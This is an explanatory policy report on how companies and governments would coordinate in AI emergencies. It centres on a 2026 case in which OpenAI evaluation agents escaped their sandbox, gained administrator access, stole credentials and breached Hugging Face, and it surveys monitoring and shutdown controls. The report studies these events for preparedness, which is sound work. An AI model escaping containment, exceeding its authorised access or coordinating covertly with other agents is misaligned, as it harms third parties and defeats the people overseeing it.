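# The role of private companies in international AI emergency response

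## What is an AI emergency, and what does an operational network do in one?

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or imminently threatens severe harm that no single organisation or country can contain. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) might break into hospital networks in several countries at once, or thieves might copy a powerful model and run it where its maker cannot reach it. Governments have begun to plan for such events, but private companies would hold much of the evidence and control many of the means of stopping the harm, because they train the models, own the data centres that run them and operate many of the services that a runaway system could damage.

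No official definition of an AI emergency is widely accepted. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes even definitions of the broader term "AI incident" as inconsistent and unclear. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a failure of human oversight over an autonomous AI should trigger an emergency response.

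Researchers have since proposed tighter definitions. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh) restricts the term "AI incident" to a discrete event that endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes slow-onset problems such as a model's gradual loss of accuracy. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies eight criteria in sequence to sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit only an alert to others, and those that need neither. An incident normally qualifies for coordination only if it reaches the top two grades of a five-grade severity scale and is spreading across borders. Three events qualify immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights (the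 trained numbers that make it work) from its developer's systems, and a loss of control by the developer. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that this exception is justified because the time to intervene is short and no single actor sees the whole path from first sign to final harm.

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and found that five needed international coordination. One of the five was psychological harm among chatbot users, which Karson and Koh would presumably exclude. Their narrower definition is more useful for emergency response, because an on-call responder can do little about a harm that has no starting moment and that no single act would end. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues themselves suggest continuous monitoring, with an alarm when the rate jumps.

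### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

In October 2026, three US agencies distinguished between damage an AI agent does because someone told it to and damage it does without being told: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA. Their definitions appear in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies write "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people write "AI". President Trump dislikes the older term and coined the replacement, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

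An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These define the agent's task or maintain human oversight, and may be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an agent that obeys hostile commands planted in its input counts as instructed. The harm need not reach anyone outside the company, so most control incidents will fall far short of an emergency.

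Under the older definition in US law, a cybersecurity incident jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or it breaks or threatens to break the law or security rules. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while information or a system is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

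In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a clear example of a control incident. It had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Gomez and colleagues include among their ten cases a group of Chinese-linked state hackers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. This was a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the agent was working for the people who directed it.

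The categories overlapped in the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) describes as a digital repository of AI technology. The event was both an intrusion at Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to keep its own models within bounds. It probably fell short of an emergency. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company removed it and rebuilt the affected machines. Other control incidents need not involve computer security. The agencies mention agents that make unauthorised payments or move physical machinery.

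An investigator has to know what an agent's operator told it to do to distinguish a criminal attack from an accident, and the victim usually does not know this. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind the agents or who was running them. It therefore could not have known whether it was facing a criminal or somebody else's accident. This matters for the first response, because a criminal has to be shut out, while the operator of a stray agent can be asked to switch it off.

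The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. It would be a near-miss, for example, if an agent found a working password to a system outside its task and its operator stopped it before it logged in. Gomez and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any narrowly averted incident that reveals a weakness other companies or countries may share. Their example is Moltbook, a platform for AI agents that had left a database exposed. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but an attacker with the same access could have done a great deal. International aviation rules require near-misses to be investigated without assigning blame. As of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues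 found no binding AI framework that requires companies even to report them.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. The paper is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table follows the paper's comparison.

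| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
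| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Sharing is mostly voluntary and depends on trust, because a company will stop being candid if it expects to be fined or sued for what it shares. Reporting is usually a legal duty that applies when an event meets set criteria. In a response, the affected developer's technical, legal and security staff act first and bring in outsiders as needed. The Forum warns that an authority able to receive reports may still lack the capacity to act on them. Its members would bear any reporting duty, so the brief's objections to broad duties deserve somewhat less weight, but the distinction between reporting and response does not depend on those objections.

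In the Hugging Face case, neither public reporting nor an existing agreement to share information connected the victim with the source. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public. OpenAI had belonged since March 2025 to the Forum's agreement to exchange findings about threats, but Hugging Face was not among the six member companies. Willison records in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day of the disclosure, and that neither side then saw the connection. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly named itself as the source the next day, five days after the disclosure,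 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Part of the delay arose because OpenAI was still working out what its models had done, and no outside network could have passed on what OpenAI had not yet found.

### What makes a network operational

An operational network is a standing set of named technical contacts in different organisations who exchange evidence and act together during an incident. The contacts are named in advance because it is hard to establish who somebody is during an emergency. A stranger who calls to say that your agents are attacking a hospital may be telling the truth, or may be an attacker trying to make you shut something down. In a checklist drawn up after the July incident, the training organisation SANS asks companies whether their plans cover a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call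 and what to request. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise developers to open a channel for affected outsiders to reach them.

Those contacts have to answer at any hour. The agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week.

Members also need to agree in advance on who may see what they send. Much of what they share is indicators, which are technical traces, such as an address, an account or a file signature, that let another organisation recognise the same incident. An attacker who sees an indicator can learn that the defenders have noticed, and an indicator can also expose a customer, so security teams label what they send. The agencies' October document is marked TLP:CLEAR, which lets recipients share it without restriction. Stricter labels in the same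 scheme limit a message to one organisation or to the people who received it.

The remaining requirement is authority to act. A contact who receives a warning at the weekend but can't suspend an account without permission on Monday adds little. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers build mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly, and someone on duty must have permission to use them. Authority is harder to establish between organisations. Analysts at Chatham House, the London policy institute, observe that decisions in a crisis come quickly when people recognise the decision-maker's authority as legitimate, and stall when they contest it. They add that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones.

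Unlike an operational network, a diplomatic hotline lets one government tell another that a malfunction is not an attack, which no company could credibly do on a state's behalf. However, the people using it don't have the logs or controls. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described it in mid-November as still under development. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Karson and Koh point out that the US–China defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the Hainan air collision in 2001. They want the AI channel to have technical staff and be used routinely, which would bring it closer to an operational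 network, but they would still limit it to communication.

Reporting to a regulator is slower by design, because a regulator's task is oversight and it can wait for a reliable report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). By Willison's account, the agents at Hugging Face gained administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours. People trying to stop the agents need a report within the hour, even if it is incomplete.

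### Who would have to act

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, offer a scenario that brings most of the participants together: an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which government agency would own the problem and what legal powers would stop it. The parties involved would be these:

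- The frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable general-purpose models, knows the model and how it behaves.
- The cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, owns the rented machines.
- The chip firm, such as Nvidia, designs the processors inside them.
- The model-hosting platform, such as Hugging Face, distributes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and may find a stray copy among them.
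- The affected third party, perhaps a bank or a hospital, may see the damage first while knowing least about its cause.
- The government agency has legal powers and a line to its counterparts abroad.

Governments seem least prepared where they depend most on the companies in that list. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a range of scenarios. They judged that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of the 12. They also tended to rate capabilities as less available at short notice when they involved privately owned AI infrastructure. The ratings are the researchers' own, with at most two for each capability, and they treat the results as tentative.

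According to a participant from Cisco, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia joined the FBI and the NSA in a tabletop exercise led by CISA. SecurityWeek reports that the scenario concerned incidents that jeopardise AI systems, so the exercise did not test how the group would respond if an AI system caused the emergency. Taking part in an exercise also does not settle what role a company would have in a real emergency, including one that crosses borders. A government could make companies members of the response, who call one another directly and share in the decisions, or it could only collect their reports and send them instructions.

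## How did the companies coordinate when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems on 13 July 2026, but a week passed before it or OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack without their usual safeguards when agents running on those models left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines behind its public service. Most of the evidence about what followed comes from the two companies. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Hugging Face followed its first notice with a detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue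 AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July, so it stops before the two companies had spoken.

### Who knew what, and when

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems. It detects and contains them. | Does not know that its agents are involved. |
| 16 | Publishes a notice, having told law enforcement. Does not know the source. | Learns of the intrusion from the notice. |
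| 17 | Hears from OpenAI. | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data. |
| 19 | | Receives an internal alert about odd activity in its test environment. Sees no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials. | Asks Hugging Face to replace credentials it has found, and realises that both are probably investigating one event. |
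| 21 | | Names itself publicly as the source. |

The companies therefore made the connection seven days after containment, and the public learned of it a day later. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, gives a longer figure because it counts from the start of the intrusion.

The accounts differ on several other dates. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which begins on 9 July. Calcalist reports that Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, dated the start of the intrusion to 11 July. Counting from 9 July includes the time the agents spent on other people's machines before they reached Hugging Face's.

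The date when Hugging Face detected the intrusion is less clear. In its notice, published on a Thursday, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The Journal reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests Saturday 11 July. If Hugging Face detected the agents on Monday, they had most of a weekend undisturbed, but if it detected them on Saturday, it spent the weekend trying to stop them. The company's later decision to have serious alerts reach someone on any day of the week fits the Monday date somewhat better.

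Sources also disagree on the date of OpenAI's first contact. Willison put it on 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The date in OpenAI's written report, 17 July, is probably more reliable because the company had three more weeks to check its records.

The accounts differ more seriously on when OpenAI understood its own role. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after Hugging Face's notice. If so, OpenAI already knew when it approached Hugging Face as a worried customer the next day. However, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, took the Reuters reporting to mean that OpenAI realised some time after 16 July, with the first signs appearing inside the company over the following weekend. That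 fits OpenAI's own record, so Fox Business probably condensed the timeline.

### What a shared channel could have shortened

On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server, as well as the account on an outside service where the agents had stored the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face therefore had an indicator that OpenAI could have recognised immediately. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the hostname, but it may well have had it by 16 July, because by then it had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and extract indicators from them. If it had been able to send its indicators that day to the main developers' security teams, under a label that kept them private, OpenAI could perhaps have replied within hours, saving up to four days. Sharing the indicators as soon as containment was complete might have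 saved most of the week.

The call on 17 July was a missed opportunity. The two companies had the relevant evidence, but OpenAI was asking about its own data as a customer, and they do not seem to have compared technical traces. Even if Hugging Face had noticed the hostname, it could reasonably have concluded that the attacker had broken into OpenAI as well. Interpreting this kind of indicator requires someone at the company that runs the server who can explain what it does and who was using it.

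If the two companies had connected their findings earlier, OpenAI might have avoided a breach of its own systems, although Hugging Face would not have benefited because it had already removed the agents. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 19 July, while the hacking tests were still running, agents in OpenAI's test environment gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. But it blocked the whole evaluation once it had connected the findings, and it would presumably have done so sooner if it had learned of the connection on 16 or 17 July.

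A week without attribution could do more damage if the companies were in different countries. Schneier argues that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew the source, and Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reports that the FBI had been alerted well before OpenAI noticed anything. In Schneier's scenario, officials would have spent that week deciding how to treat what looked like a foreign attack, while the only company able to explain it did not know its model was responsible.

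### What a channel could not have fixed

OpenAI had no warning to send on 11 July, although it had already received several signals. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a shared server, and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking evaluation that later led to the intrusion. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

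On 5 July, after the server had failed under the agents' activity, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and restricted access. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' messages to one another were, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. At the time, it treated these events as internal problems, so it would have had little reason to report them to a network for warning other companies.

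OpenAI was also slow to act on the alert that finally worked. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The agents read the 956 secrets during that time. OpenAI says it is now building a system that will end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, when it already understood the attack. If the claim is roughly right, OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face before any damage occurred. The agents had been asking one another for material hosted on Hugging Face since 8 July, so OpenAI's staff would have known which company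 to warn. They would still have needed a contact there who could act on a weekend.

Since the incident, OpenAI has begun to write rules on who decides whether to pause a test, isolate a system or notify affected parties.

### The other companies involved

The incident also reached companies that had no part in the test. Modal Labs, a New York firm, rents computing power to customers, who use it to run their own code. The agents took over one Modal customer's application and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the firm's own platform was not compromised. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this base and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, so much of the evidence about the attack came from a system that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face ran.

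Hugging Face later corrected its published timeline to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company also clarified that an unknown third party had set up the application, and that the makers of the hacking benchmark had no part in OpenAI's test. A network that circulates early findings would need a way to withdraw them, since a mistaken finding could lead other companies to cut off an innocent firm.

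OpenAI was running JFrog's software in its test environment and reported a flaw in it to JFrog on 6 July, five days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The speed is unsurprising, because security researchers customarily tell manufacturers about flaws in private. OpenAI had no comparable custom to follow on whether to warn anyone that its agents had been exploiting the flaw, or whom to warn.

OpenAI's report refers to another affected service only as "Organization 1". The agents used an account there to store files and stolen credentials from 9 to 13 July, and this account appeared in both companies' investigations. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its original disclosure to say that the agents had entered four accounts on four services as part of the incident. More than two weeks had passed since the agents left Hugging Face, and OpenAI promised to continue notifying the services' owners.

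Outsiders kept finding traces of the agents' activity that OpenAI had missed or not fully described. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) cites two people who said that OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' malicious activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and apparently probed the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing led to the July breach.

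Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the behaviour in May could have prevented the larger attack, but this is hard to establish because OpenAI saw worse behaviour in June and July and carried on. The discovery is better evidence that people outside a developer can identify its agents once they know what to look for. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the probing matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee" and called on developers to release more data about incidents that affect other companies' systems.

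### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted AI to help it read more than 17,000 events. It first sent the logs to leading models that run on their makers' servers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. They were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Forlini.

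Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing firm Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, so the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives security teams fuller use of its models for defensive work, but by then Hugging Face had contained the attack and done much of the analysis.

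Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a model they can run themselves, though it did not object to safety filters as such. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that a team planning to rely on a commercial model should first test it on real malicious material.

A responder could also ask the providers of hosted models to approve its staff in advance. This would suit a hospital, which probably lacks the hardware and specialists to run a large model itself. But the hospital would have to send its logs, which might contain working passwords, to an outside company. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model in July, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it. Hosted models can also become unavailable for unrelated reasons. US export controls kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June,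 according to Tom's Hardware. A larger responder would benefit from arranging both options and knowing whom to call at each provider if a filter blocks its work outside business hours.

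## What can developers, cloud providers and chip firms do that governments cannot?

In July 2026, Hugging Face could remove OpenAI's agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI, or a company running OpenAI's servers, could stop the models driving them.

In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers described AI risk as "a public problem in private hands" in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Governments have a duty to protect national security, but the people who best understand how AI models work and fail are employees of the companies that build them. Nuclear technology, by contrast, was developed in government laboratories such as Los Alamos. According to CNAS, private companies own almost 94% of AI computing power in the United States, which hosts about three-quarters of the world's total.

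Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of governments in general in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper. They argue that companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Regulators largely lack the computers, staff and legal authority to examine a company's model independently, though the paper makes an exception for China, where the state directs the laboratories. In the first hours of an emergency, governments would depend on some companies far more than others, and neither account shows otherwise.

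### Developers

An AI agent consists of a model and a smaller program that gives the model its task and carries out its commands. If the developer hosts the model, the smaller program can run on any computer, but it has to contact the developer's servers at every step. The developer can therefore stop the agent in every country at once by refusing these requests, whereas a victim can only block it from their own network.

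The developer's servers also log these requests. The logs can link an attack to an account and show what the user asked for.

Developers can do more than cut off an account when a released model turns out to be dangerous. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early, detailed list of their options. The table follows its five categories.

| Measure | What the developer does | Main weakness |
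|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Blocks certain accounts, or serves only approved ones | An attacker can open new accounts or hijack approved ones |
| Limit the rate | Caps requests per hour | Slows the harm without ending it |
| Restrict capabilities | Filters outputs or limits how far the model can act alone | Skilled users find ways round filters, which can also block defenders |
| Restrict uses | Bans high-stakes applications or cuts access to the web and other tools | A ban works only if the developer knows what its customers are doing |
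| Shut down | Withdraws the model, cuts the power or deletes it | Also cuts off customers who depend on it |

These measures take effect within seconds or minutes, but deciding to use them can take much longer. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented incident in which a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. An automatic limit suspends most access when too many customers mark answers as unsatisfactory. The security team finishes its analysis by 5 am, while the chief executive is asleep, but the company's written plan allows the team leader to shut the model down, and the leader does so. OpenAI had no such automatic limit in July, and its staff took hours to act on the decisive alert. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up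 to the 2023 paper, adds that developers need to log continuously and set thresholds for action in advance.

Withdrawing a model becomes harder as more people rely on it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many dependent customers. Suddenly withdrawing a model that a hospital or an emergency service relies on could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to warn such customers first and to have a substitute ready, such as an older model. They also suggest limiting service to a short list of approved users.

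None of this works once someone else has the model's weights, because a person with a copy needs no account and leaves no logs with the developer. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework for this reason, and they expect that a developer would probably have no control over stolen copies either. A developer therefore has to secure the weights before an emergency. Once others have copies, it cannot shut them down, but it can still share what it knows about the model, such as its capabilities and how to recognise its behaviour.

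The main change since 2023 is that the danger can also come from a developer's own tests. O'Brien and colleagues wrote about models that customers were already using, and they saw no evidence that the models of the time could devise a sophisticated cyberattack on their own. The July intrusion came from an internal test, so blocking customers or limiting their requests would not have helped. Developers now need the same rapid controls over their own experiments as over their public services. In one respect, these controls should be easier to use on experiments, because stopping a test does not cut off customers such as hospitals.

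### Cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers take on four roles in AI regulation: protecting the models they host, keeping records, checking what customers are doing, and cutting off those who break the rules.

Cloud providers already hold much of the information they would need. They know a customer's billing details and internet addresses, what hardware it has rented, and for how long. They also monitor power use and the traffic between machines. They can calculate the most computing a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips rented by the top speed of each chip and the length of the rental. They normally can't see the customer's code and data, because cloud services are designed to keep these private.

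A customer's pattern of computer use can indicate the type of work. Training a large model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy data traffic between them and little to the outside world. In one set of experiments, software distinguished between AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the test data were cleaner than real-world data, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A mistake would be even worse if the provider suspended customers automatically.

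Heim and colleagues distinguish between cutting off an account, which a cloud provider can do easily and does routinely, and cutting off a particular model, which it cannot do because it doesn't know which model a customer is running. In an emergency, a provider can act almost at once if responders give it an account name or an internet address. If they say only that a stolen model is running somewhere in its data centres, it can do little more than look for new customers with unusually heavy use. The account name or address has to come from a victim or the developer.

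A stray agent is even harder for a provider to notice. The program that controls an agent can run on one cheap machine while the model runs elsewhere, so it would not stand out in a search for large-scale computing. The agents' activity on Modal's machines in July needed far less computing power than Heim and colleagues had in mind. So a cloud provider is more useful for tracing and stopping an agent that someone else has found than for finding it.

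Customers can also hide from a provider by giving false details or dividing their work among several companies so that no provider sees all of it. Providers could counter this by comparing records. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a telephone line between cloud providers and law enforcement, but point out that investigators would first have to trace the incident to the right provider.

Heim and colleagues built their proposal on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which was to require providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Egan and colleagues still described the identity rule as a proposal that November. A provider's knowledge of its customers therefore depends largely on its billing and its own policies.

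Some developers run their own data centres instead of using outside providers, and others are closely tied to a single cloud company. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to this internal use, but even then no independent company could cut the developer off. If a developer that owns its machines refuses to stop a model, or has lost control of the machines, a government would have to send someone to the data centre.

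### Chip firms

Chip firms can do less in an emergency than their importance to the industry suggests. Nvidia, for example, does not operate most of its processors after selling them.

A chip firm can currently search its sales records to find a chip's first buyer, but the records may not show who has the chip now. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, tracing smuggled chips requires following a trail through many companies and countries, and the US export-control agency has very few resources for this. Such a search would probably take days or weeks.

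A chip firm can also write security updates for its firmware, the software built into the hardware. However, Heim and colleagues list installing these updates among the data-centre operator's tasks, so an operator can keep running the old version. An update would be vital if attackers were exploiting a flaw in the chips, but it would not stop a model that was using the chips normally.

Chips that have already been sold have no general off switch, and Nvidia opposes creating one. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, quotes Nvidia's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware".

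Location verification is closer to available. NBC News reported that Nvidia had announced technology in December 2025 that could meet some of the bill's requirements, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that a delay-based method has been shown to work on Nvidia's H100 chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signals travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Processing time inflates this limit, so using several servers would give a better estimate. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that chips able to "call home" in this way did not yet exist at scale.

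The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China, would require some form of location check on advanced chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's own announcement suggests that he is broadly right about the technology.

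The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026, though it may be soon. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it among three chip bills that senators expected to attach to the defence bill Congress passes every year. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, although Faisal mainly discusses another, which would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China.

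Even if it passes, the Act would do little to speed up an emergency response. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement, and periodic inspections could satisfy it without any signal from the chip. Rehman has no legal training, but both points are clear from the quoted text. An earlier version, quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, explicitly does not require kill switches or any mechanism that limits how a chip works. A chip's location also does not reveal which model it is running. It could help investigators find a hidden data centre over several weeks, but it could not help a hospital during an attack.

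### What only governments have

Governments have five means of action that companies lack.

Governments have intelligence and secret technical knowledge that companies lack. A spy agency may know that a foreign state is behind an attack when no company's logs would show it. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear security agency since early 2024 to assess whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because a company can't lawfully hold all the information needed to judge this.

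A company that shares a customer's data or suspends a service may be sued for it, and only the law can remove that risk. A US law that protected companies from liability when they shared cyber threat information lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November.

Companies cannot make diplomatic commitments on behalf of countries, as governments can. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on helping each other after nuclear accidents.

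Police can enter a data centre by force, seize the machines and arrest the owner. If the owner's government refuses to act, other governments are left with diplomatic pressure, sanctions, sabotage or military action.

A government can order a company to hand over evidence or stop a service. In June, for example, US export controls took the model Fable 5 offline. But the US government's power to give such an order within hours, to any company and for any kind of AI emergency, is much less certain.

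Egan and colleagues reviewed the US powers as of 1 November 2025. The cyber defence agency CISA can issue emergency directives that take effect within hours or days, and in 2024 it told federal agencies to disconnect a flawed remote-access product within two days. These directives do not bind private companies, except where they run systems for the government. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only to emergencies that come wholly or largely from abroad, so it would be awkward to use against a runaway model from a Californian laboratory. The Defense Production Act gives the president wide power over domestic industry, but its main provisions had expired by then.

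Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to fill such gaps with emergency powers that take effect when an incident meets set conditions. An official could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a company's operations, subject to court review.

### Must companies be inside the response?

The argument for including companies is that they have the logs needed to explain an incident and the controls that can stop it. Egan and colleagues expect AI companies and cloud providers to be among the first to detect an incident. An agent can also do serious damage before an official finds the right person to call, so on this view a response that excludes companies will always be late.

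A state can compel companies to act in an emergency without making them members of a response group. Airlines must refuse to board certain passengers and banks must act to stop illegal payments, as Heim and colleagues point out, but neither needs a seat in a government's crisis meetings to do so. Being able to carry out emergency measures is therefore not enough to justify membership. The need for speed does not necessarily justify it either, since a law could require a developer to suspend an account or end a test automatically whenever an agent exceeds a set limit, which would be faster than a telephone call between members.

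However, an order has to say who must do what, and early in an emergency nobody may know. For a week in July, no government could have known to send OpenAI an order, because neither OpenAI nor the other company knew whose agents were responsible. Combining the two companies' evidence provided the answer. Responders can combine evidence this way only if they can share incomplete findings and ask questions that no one could have written into an order beforehand.

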